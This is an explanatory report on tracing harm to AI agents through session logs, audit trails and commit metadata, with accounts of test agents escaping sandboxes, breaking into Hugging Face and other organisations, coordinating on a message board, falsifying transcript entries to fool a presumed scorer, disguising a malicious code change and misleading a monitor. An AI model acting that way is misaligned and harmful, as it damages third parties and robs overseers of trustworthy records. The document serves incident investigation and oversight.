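# Tracing harm to AI agents: session logs, commit tags and audit trails

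## What investigators must establish, and which records could show it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a payment account. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running, such as an engineer who asks a coding agent to repair a program or a shop that uses an agent to answer customers. Operators seldom develop the model themselves, and most rent it from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which runs the model on its own computers and logs each use against an account.

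The model only produces text. To act, it writes a request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. A request and its result together make up a tool call. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, specifies the format of both. The session log, or transcript, is the ordered record of one run. It contains the instructions, the tool calls, and the reasoning the model writes before it acts, known as its chain of thought.

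When an agent that can run commands deletes the wrong data or pays the wrong person, investigators must establish which action caused the harm, who or what took it, for whom, and why. This is called attribution. It depends on an audit trail, a set of records that lets someone other than the actor reconstruct who did what, when and with whose permission. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) was an early proposal to log agents' inputs and outputs for this purpose.

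### The four questions

Investigators have to find out which action caused the harm and whether a person or an agent took it. If an agent did, they also have to find out whose agent it was, which model it ran on, and why it acted. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. For example, a company may know which command destroyed its database, and exactly when it ran, without knowing who issued it.

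To identify an action, investigators need a record detailed enough to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent calling a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. Records can also omit context. In another of the paper's examples, an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version and a person has approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the run was clean or involved an attempt to get round the policy.

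When a person and an agent work through one account, it is hard to tell their actions apart because nothing in the account's history distinguishes them. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines one such history at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. The company required a colleague to approve each proposed change before it joined the main code. Between 28 September and 16 October 2026, Manji's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, approved 86 such changes. Saved transcripts show that an agent session submitted each approval, but GitHub recorded all 86 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

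The transcripts showed who submitted the approvals, but not who had decided on each one. Manji had made some of the decisions and a session passed them on, while Manji had left others to the session and kept no note of which were which. Investigators asking whether a person or an agent did something may therefore need to establish both who issued the command and who decided on it, since the two may differ.

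Investigators must separately establish who operated the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither the victim nor the company hosting the model can link the harm to an operator on its own. The victim sees the harmful actions, the network traffic and whatever accounts the agent used, but none of these identifies the operator. The company sees the text going into and out of the model and the account behind it, but not what the agent did in the outside world.

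The reason for an action is usually the least certain finding. An agent may have followed an instruction, obeyed hostile text planted in a web page, mistaken one system for another, or acted on a tendency acquired in training. A transcript can confirm or exclude the instruction and the planted text, because both would appear among the model's inputs. It is much weaker evidence about tendencies, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its action. Manji reports a small case in which an agent under explicit orders to research, report and take no action merged two code changes anyway on 19 August. The orders rule out the explanation that someone asked for the merges, but they do not show why the agent made them.

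### Who writes each record, and who holds it

The software that runs the agent writes the session log, and the operator usually holds it. With Claude Code, a coding agent, the log is a plain text file on the user's own machine. According to Anthropic, its developer, the file records anything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. Claude Code deletes the file after 30 days by default, and users can switch the logging off. The company hosting the model may also hold a partial copy, containing the inputs and outputs of each model call with a time, a session identifier and an account. A complete session log is relevant to all four questions and is the only one of the five records discussed here that provides much evidence of why the agent acted, but the operator can edit or lose it.

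A tool-call record covers less than a full session log. It may be an extract from that log, or a separate record kept by a monitoring service or the tool's provider. For an agent that manages incidents in its Azure cloud, Microsoft lists fields for the tool's name, the arguments, the output and an identifier that pairs each request with its result. Neighbouring entries record the model's name, the conversation thread and any approval or rejection by the user. A provider that runs the tool can write the record itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, logs calls to its own tool server with a copy of the request, the caller's identity and a session identifier. Investigators can use such entries to establish what the agent did and often which session it acted in, but the entries mostly don't show why it acted.

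The affected system, such as a database, mail server or bank ledger, writes its own log, which the system's owner holds. This log is the best evidence that an action took effect, provided someone turned logging on. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, logs no statements by default and starts each log line with only a time and a process number. An administrator has to add the user name and choose which statements to log. Even then, the log identifies the account that connected, which may belong to a person, a program or both.

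A commit is one recorded change to a body of code, and its metadata includes a named author, a time and a message. Some coding agents add a co-author trailer, a line at the end of the message that names the agent. Whoever makes the commit supplies these details, and everyone with a copy of the repository has them. A trailer is decent evidence that an agent contributed to the change, and it may name the product or model. A missing trailer is weak evidence of anything, since agents don't always add one. At Bashi AI, some sessions added trailers and others did not. Manji checked 342 proposed changes from the lead account that had no agent marker and found that an agent session had opened 330 of them.

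A label on a payment or web request is a field that marks the transaction as an agent's and may also name the agent or its operator. The agent's software or an intermediary attaches the label, and the merchant, website or service that receives it holds the record. Labels can help show whether an agent acted and whose it was, but not why it acted. Their reliability depends on who attached them. AWS adds a marker to requests that reach its services through the tool servers it manages, and callers cannot forge that marker. If customers run the tool server, their own software sets the marker. If an agent uses a shell to send the same request directly, the request carries no marker and uses the developer's ordinary credentials.

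It matters who wrote each of these records. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) criticizes conventional logs because the party whose conduct is in question writes, stores and displays them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works through a constructed case in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve each email attachment before an agent sends it outside. For one email, three separately written records agree: the agent's log cites a permission, the permission server holds a person's approval of it, and the mail gateway logs delivery of the same file to the same recipient four seconds after the approval. For another email, the agent's log holds only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the permission server has no matching record. If the server's log is complete, that email broke the policy, whatever the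 agent's log contains. Tamper-evident logs let a reader detect later changes to an entry, but they cannot restore an event that nobody recorded.

### An invented example: the missing customer table

The following case, including its names and log entries, is invented. On 12 November 2026 an engineer, Dana Reyes, asks a coding agent to delete old test tables from a database. The agent works in a shell on Reyes's laptop, where the saved login connects to the company's live database instead of the test copy. It deletes the customer table, then commits a clean-up script to the company's code repository. The company forwards tool calls to a central monitoring service, and its database logs deletions with the user name. The database entry below uses the fields of pgAudit, an add-on that writes audit entries for PostgreSQL.

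| Record | Invented entry | What remains unknown if this record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Session log (laptop) | 14:01, instruction from Reyes: clear the old test tables. Reasoning: "`customers` looks like leftover test data." Then the deletion command and its result. | What Reyes asked for, and what the agent had read and written before it acted |
| Tool-call record (monitoring service) | `14:03:27, session 58c2, model example-3, shell, psql -c "DROP TABLE customers", result: DROP TABLE` | Once the session log has also gone, whether the agent or Reyes issued the command, and which model was running |
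| Database log (company) | `14:03:27 UTC dreyes crm [48211]: SESSION,1,1,DDL,DROP TABLE,TABLE,public.customers,DROP TABLE customers` | Whether the command reached the live database, except on the word of the agent's own records |
| Commit metadata (code repository) | `Author: Dana Reyes, 14:09, "Add clean-up script", Co-authored-by: Example Agent` | Whether an agent helped to write the script, which could delete the table again if someone reran it |
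| Request label (database connection) | `application_name: psql` | Very little, because Reyes's own sessions carry the same label |

The label in the last row is useless because this agent connected to PostgreSQL through `psql`, the standard command-line program, which uses its own name as the application name whoever is typing. A program can set that name to any short text, so a connector built for agents might have included a label identifying it as one. The commit is also weak evidence, because it dates from six minutes after the deletion and its trailer only concerns who wrote a script.

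Suppose the company's insurer asks about the loss seven weeks later. If the agent's software deletes session logs after 30 days by default, and nobody changed that setting, the log is gone. The monitoring service still ties the command to an agent session, so the insurer can learn that an agent deleted the table. But the insurer would have to rely on Reyes's account of whether Reyes told it to, unless the company hosting the model kept its copy of the log. Without the monitoring service, the insurer would have only the database log, a script with a trailer, and the engineer's denial.

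That database entry accurately records what a connection did after logging in as `dreyes`. It misleads because readers assume the account name identifies the person who acted, which was fairly safe while only Reyes had the login. *Five Primitives* states that when an agent acts under a person's credentials, every later log shows the action exactly as if the person had taken it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the same gap and points to credentials that identify both the person and the agent acting for them. AWS already does something close to this for one of its agents, whose calls to other services appear under the agent's own role and carry the identity of the user who started the agent.

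Investigators can just as easily blame the agent for something Reyes did. Once they learn that an agent had Reyes's login, they may attribute everything the account did to the agent, even though Reyes could have deleted the table by hand while a session was open. If the session log didn't contain the delete command, that would point to Reyes, but only if the log was complete. Matching records by time can also produce errors. Manji paired agents' commands with events on GitHub, allowing ten minutes for direct commands and up to four hours for scripts that waited on tests. A hand check of 30 pairs found one wrong match, in which the method had credited a merge to a command that someone had stopped, when a later agent command had made the merge.

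### Attribution and responsibility

If all five records survive and agree, the company knows that an agent running on a particular model deleted the table, that Reyes had started the agent, and that the agent's written reasoning described the table as test data. It does not yet know who should be held responsible for the loss. Reyes left a live login within the agent's reach. The company may have issued that login for routine work, or forbidden its use with agents. The agent's maker may have let it delete data without asking for approval. Weighing these facts requires contracts, workplace rules, law and some view of what a careful person would have done, and the logs don't contain most of that.

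Investigators of computer break-ins have long made a similar distinction. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine an attack came from, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. Lin imagines an office where network records show that Susan's computer deleted a colleague's file. Susan denies it. She may be lying or have forgotten, or someone may have tricked her or posed as her. If Susan uses an AI agent, the agent may also have deleted the file, with her general permission to act but without her permission for this deletion. In that case nobody pressed the keys for that command, so investigators could identify the machine but could not name a person who typed the command.

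Writers on agent records use the word "responsible" for different things. For Chocron and colleagues, the operator responsible for an agent is whoever deployed it, even if they intended no harm. Nian and colleagues want an audit to recover the chain from user to agent to tool and to decide whether the system broke a stated policy. Zhao and colleagues don't go as far as assigning legal responsibility, and hold that even a full set of records can't show what a user intended.

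People judge blame by intention as well as by the order of events. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants read about harms involving two parties. When a human and an AI both intended the harm, participants saw the human as the greater cause, even when the human was further back in the chain of events. When only one party intended it, participants saw that party as more of a cause and blamed it more, whether it was the human or the AI. A log can show each party's place in the chain, but intention is the hardest thing to establish from the records.

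## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: two sets of logs that had to be joined

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some of the models' safeguards and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the open internet. Agents got out of the sandboxes, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them to begin the intrusion.

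Hugging Face had records of the intruder's actions but did not know who was running it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but until 20 July nobody there had connected them with a break-in at another company.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. It described many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, run by software that looked like a framework for security research. The company did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model whose user had got round the safeguards or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Both guesses were wrong, and both assumed an attacker who meant to break in.

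Hugging Face used AI agents to read the log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a longer reconstruction, followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes its account of the evidence in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The pace suggests automation, but it doesn't prove that an AI model was choosing the commands, because human attackers also use scripts.

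The agents' own logs came from a machine that belonged to neither company. Agents had broken into a code-testing service that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base for the attack. While shutting down the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base, then matched the commands in them with log entries from its own platform. Agents had encrypted many of their commands, and GLM-5.2 deciphered most of these.

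Without the logs from that base, Hugging Face would probably have missed the early part of the campaign. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a post on noze's company blog, lists 3,779 actions for 9 July, 1,135 for the 10th, 7,677 for the 11th, 3,892 for the 12th and 1,130 for the 13th. Agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July, and more than a quarter of the recovered actions came before that day. The total covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover and doesn't show how many agents took part. The passages Schneier quotes refer throughout to "the agent", in the singular.

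### Signals at OpenAI from May to early July

OpenAI had been looking at related activity for weeks before the intrusion. Its technical report of 26 August describes the sequence of events. The company had given its sandboxes access to Artifactory, a server that stores software packages, so that agents could install programs without going to the internet. In May, agents in training runs started leaving each other notes on that server. Around 26 May, an internal team observed some of this activity, along with internet access that the rules forbade.

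On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server, and the next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that an intruder had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, saved a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

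According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or see why communication between agents mattered. The responders who handled the June alert had already identified the board from the company's records, but their finding did not reach the people who decided whether testing should continue. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

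Shared logins made the server's records harder to use. Many runs reached Artifactory with the same credential, so an entry under that login could show that an agent had made a request but not which agent. A person and several agent sessions had shared one account at Bashi AI, whereas at OpenAI the login was shared by a very large number of agents working on different tasks. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July. Two days later, agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server through a route that, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, required no login. Messages were then identified only by the names the agents had chosen for themselves.

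### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own research systems. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs that afternoon. They had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

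The connection came through a storage account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had been keeping stolen credentials and attack files there. OpenAI copied the files before removing them, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face added that it had found both the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

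These three matches differ in strength. Two separate attackers can steal the same credential, and OpenAI's report treats that match only as a sign that the companies might be investigating one incident. The storage account belonged to an ordinary user whose password had leaked publicly, so other people could have been using it. The server name was the only match that pointed to OpenAI, but it would also fit an outside attacker who had broken into OpenAI first and reached Hugging Face from there. Investigators needed the transcripts, which show the agents' own tool calls against Hugging Face, to rule out that explanation.

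OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face first saw the server name, so it's unclear whether Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI sooner. The evidence was split between the victim and the model's host, much as Chocron and colleagues describe. The two sides exchanged information only because OpenAI wanted some passwords cancelled.

### An outside review of the transcripts

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200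 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. To get the figure of 700, they used an AI model that read every transcript for signs of participation. The figure includes agents that did preparatory work, such as searching for exposed Hugging Face credentials, as well as those that ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

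The first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had picked about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the first set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a plain text search for mentions of the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had.

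With the larger set, the reviewers found the exact tool call behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and the probable agent behind six more. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's messages. This is good evidence about the board but weaker evidence about the attack, because both the search and the test started from the board. The reviewers would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, unless it was among the 285 that OpenAI had picked first.

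### Missing times and missing stretches

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it did not have the time or computing power to reconstruct them, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them. An agent sometimes saw the real time in the result of a tool call, for instance after asking the computer for the date. The reviewers used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at one step and 14:10 ten steps later, the method would put the third step after the first reading at 14:03, even if one of the ten steps had taken eight minutes.

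To check the method, they removed known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes. The trials somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to be close together. Where known times were sparse, or near the start or end of a run, estimates could be off by hours, and the worst was off by about nine. OpenAI also looked up exact times for 20 actions. The fixed points were accurate to within a few seconds, and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

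Errors of this size matter little for reconstructing the general course of the attack, but more for deciding which agent did something first. One attempt to falsify a record seemed to predate the message board, and the reviewers put this down to a misordered transcript, a bad time estimate or a misreading of the event.

Most transcripts also lacked some activity. The agents' computers sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which wiped the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's own memory. The reviewers estimate that this erased 3 to 4% of activity after agents reached the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from a wiped stretch. The agent that sent them later found them on the board and remarked in its reasoning that it did not remember writing them. The messages survived because another machine stored them, and without them nobody could have told that this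 part of the transcript was missing. An unknown share of transcripts also stopped early. Allowing for such losses, the reviewers think they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

They also can't explain why a large share of the agents, including every main coordinator of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect an outside process ended the runs, but did not check the final entries.

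### False entries

Some agents falsified their own records. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check from their transcripts whether they had obtained the flag in the permitted way. Many had already worked out the flag in other ways, so they looked for ways to make the transcript show a legitimate success. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have submitted the flag they already had.

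Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false tool-call entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they read. In these entries, the recorded result is not what the recorded command would have produced. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the AI search that found these transcripts missed some cases the reviewers already knew about. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

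Every false entry the reviewers found was a small test and easy to spot. They found no transcript in which an agent had used false entries to hide a large part of its work, though they acknowledge that a thorough falsification might leave nothing to find. They doubt that one took place mainly because they would have expected to see some moderately severe cases as well. The agents' preparations were also visible in the transcripts, and the agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning. In the cases the reviewers saw, that reasoning openly described what the agent was trying to fake, though reading it would not expose an agent that also concealed its plans.

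OpenAI's report conflicts with this finding. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The transcripts the reviewers had from OpenAI contained false results. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use some other log, but OpenAI does not describe one, and the reviewers took their transcripts to be the real record. The reviewers' finding is better supported because it rests on particular entries they examined.

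Many agents also wanted to delete earlier entries. The reviewers saw no attempt succeed by 13 July, but what happened afterwards is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the server that held it. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents changed the board in a way that matters, but they had no transcripts from that day to confirm this.

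A more ordinary false record was on Hugging Face's side. One agent opened a draft change to a private code repository to run its own code there, and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The commit message and title looked harmless, so anyone who relied on them would have misjudged what the change was for.

### How independent the review was

The main objection to calling the review independent is that OpenAI controlled the evidence. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed a list of seven questions with the reviewers. The review did not cover the agents' earlier behaviour in training, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's response or the accuracy of OpenAI's report. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They had no access to the unreleased model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI had locked away.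 Only one of their transcripts dated from before the server rebuild of 6 July, so they could add little about the June signals. Nearly everything they saw came from records kept by the company under review, a kind of record that *Five Primitives* criticizes.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The reviewers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so readers have only paraphrases of the rest. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. The reviewers say that, except where they mark it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They also write that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected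 some of their wording, but they stand by their findings.

Another weakness is how the reviewers read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too much for three people to read in six days, so the reviewers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summarised the disguised code change without making clear that it was malicious. When the reviewers had a second agent check the episode, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. The reviewers found no deliberate lies, but they are not confident that they would have caught them.

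Readers still have some reasons to trust the review. The reviewers showed that their first set of transcripts was inadequate, and OpenAI responded by giving them a much fuller one. The reviewers also published findings unfavorable to OpenAI, including the false entries. But the review is closer to an audit of a company's files, done with the company's consent, than to the independent investigations METR has called for.

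### Which action, who took it, for whom and why

Investigators know the harmful actions in considerable detail. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test and a similar one. The reviewers put the first working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July and the first commands run on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July. OpenAI's table gives 09:41 and 16:07. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI drew partly on the reviewers' work. The two accounts also differ on the number of working credentials, with the reviewers mentioning two and OpenAI fourteen. Neither report links each of Hugging Face's 17,600 actions to the agent run that produced it.

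Agents carried out the attack, and there is strong evidence that no person ordered it. The reviewers found that all or nearly all of the agents had started with an ExploitGym task, whose instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. Many then took orders from one another. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 25 mentioned a direct assignment from another agent or a division of labour. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The question here was often which of two agents had decided on an action, rather than whether a manager or an agent had, as at Bashi AI.

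Tracing an order to a particular run depended on the names agents gave themselves. On 13 July, one agent admitted posting under another agent's name by mistake, and at least 19 agents then began to sign some of their messages cryptographically. At first, the reviewers doubted that each name belonged to a single agent. With the fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its writer and found that the names were mostly reliable.

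OpenAI both developed and operated the agents. About 95% ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the reviewers can't rule out that a few ran on another model. Only OpenAI's records could show which models the agents used. Knowing whose agents they were has not settled who should be held responsible for their actions. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped the lab.

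The agents' reasons for the attack are the least certain part. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation. The reviewers, who had the agents' written reasoning, reached a different view. For about 60% of the 100 agents sampled, the main motive appeared to be learning how the scorer worked, and for roughly 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. These motives overlap, and the reviewers did not closely check the sorting, which an AI model did. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Some recognised that it was outside their task and went on anyway, including one that wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

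That agent may have been right about its task. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. This helps explain why agents looked for a way round the test, but it explains less about why so many were willing to break into another company to find one. OpenAI attributes that willingness to training. It searched the stored reasoning from past runs and found that cheating and probing beyond the task had become more common as training went on, and that the model had sometimes been rewarded for them. The reviewers did not test this explanation because how the behaviour arose in training was outside their scope.

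## Anthropic's searches of stored transcripts for harm nobody had reported

Hugging Face noticed an intrusion and then had to find out who was behind it. Anthropic instead started with its own stored transcripts, which it searched for similar cases after OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that it had played a role in that intrusion. Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and that nobody had reported any of the break-ins.

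### The July search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which an agent might have reached the internet. They identified the three incidents on 24 July. On 27 July they notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment the agents had been using. They reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months.

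The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought an agent could have got onto the internet. Six of them contained a break-in. In each, the agent had to attack a fictional company and retrieve a piece of hidden data, much as in ExploitGym. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions also put no limit on where the agent could look.

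In four of the six runs, agents using Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which happened to share the fictional company's name. They did so after failing to find the hidden data in the fictional company's systems. They took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In at least one run, the agent also deleted a user's account.

In the fifth run, an agent using Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. The agent created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which the agent used to get into that company's database.

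The sixth run used an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the agent scanned roughly 9,000 alternative targets and broke into one company's application. It later recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped.

Anthropic already had the evidence in its stored transcripts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic acknowledges that it had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. People could not have read them all. The break-in runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the three transcripts Anthropic later studied most closely each contain between about 1,300 and 2,100 actions. If Anthropic had deleted logs after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default on users' machines, the April transcripts would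 have been gone before anyone searched them.

One victim also had traces of the attack in its own records. While inside the real company's system, an Opus 4.7 agent found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. ("CTF" stands for capture the flag, the type of exercise the agents were doing.) An administrator who noticed such an account might have guessed that it came from a security exercise, but would have had little way to tell whose exercise it was.

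### The fourth incident and the wider search

The July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that staff had relied on AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January 2026.

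In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the target a network address that clashed with another machine's. The agent tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a machine belonging to an outside party, read a password in a file there and used it to gain administrator control. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. Anthropic learned of this about seven months later.

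This agent ran in the same Irregular environment as the other three models, so a complete list of runs in that environment would have included it. It also reached the internet by the same route as the research model. Anthropic doesn't explain why the July search left these transcripts out. OpenAI's first set of transcripts was also badly incomplete, and at both companies the gaps were found because outsiders were going to examine the records.

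Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team (the staff who test models for dangerous abilities), many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts for harm. For example, the first stage would normally discard the transcript of an agent that had only edited files on its own machine. If the agent had downloaded a program from a website, the transcript would go to the second stage, where Claude would judge whether the download was harmless.

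This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the search works, but not much, because they amount to only seven runs and Anthropic already knew about all of them when it designed the search. The company gives no estimate of how many harmful runs the search would miss. It could have estimated this for the first stage by closely examining a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that stage discarded. Wijk and colleagues were better placed at OpenAI, because they could test their set of transcripts against a separate record from the message board.

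An AI model reading the transcripts may also miss harm. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, on the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the Mythos 5 agent's actions, because the agent kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. With the agent's written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Removing the reasoning would not always help, though. The monitor caught the research model's attack, but Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed it if the agent had not noticed the harm and written about it. The second stage of the wider search did catch the Mythos 5 run despite the agent's reasoning, but such reasoning might still have misled it in a run that nobody yet knew about.

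### Why the searches do not give a rate of harm

When a search finds a break-in, the evidence is strong. The transcript identifies the run and the model, and the operator is known because the transcript comes from its own files. The victim can then look for matching entries in its own logs. Within days, Anthropic could tell three organisations about intrusions that none of them had detected.

The rate of such harm is much harder to estimate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible. Many of those agents may never have got online or had any reason to look beyond their target, so the figure isn't the chance that an agent with internet access will attack someone. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An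 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%.

Neither figure applies to ordinary use. In both sets of tests, the agents had instructions to hack something, and the testers had turned off safeguards that Anthropic's generally available models have. The wider search also gives little evidence about what customers' agents have done, because most of the material Anthropic lists comes from testing and training. No search can count harm in transcripts that a company deleted or never recorded. A transcript may also stop before the harm is complete, for example if someone installs a malicious package after the agent's run has ended.

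### The October disclosure and the false police tip

Anthropic's account of the wider search covered only cases as serious as the first four. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder ones. Agents had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

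Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and thinks their real-world impact was minimal. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because the company withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The organisations had also asked not to be named.

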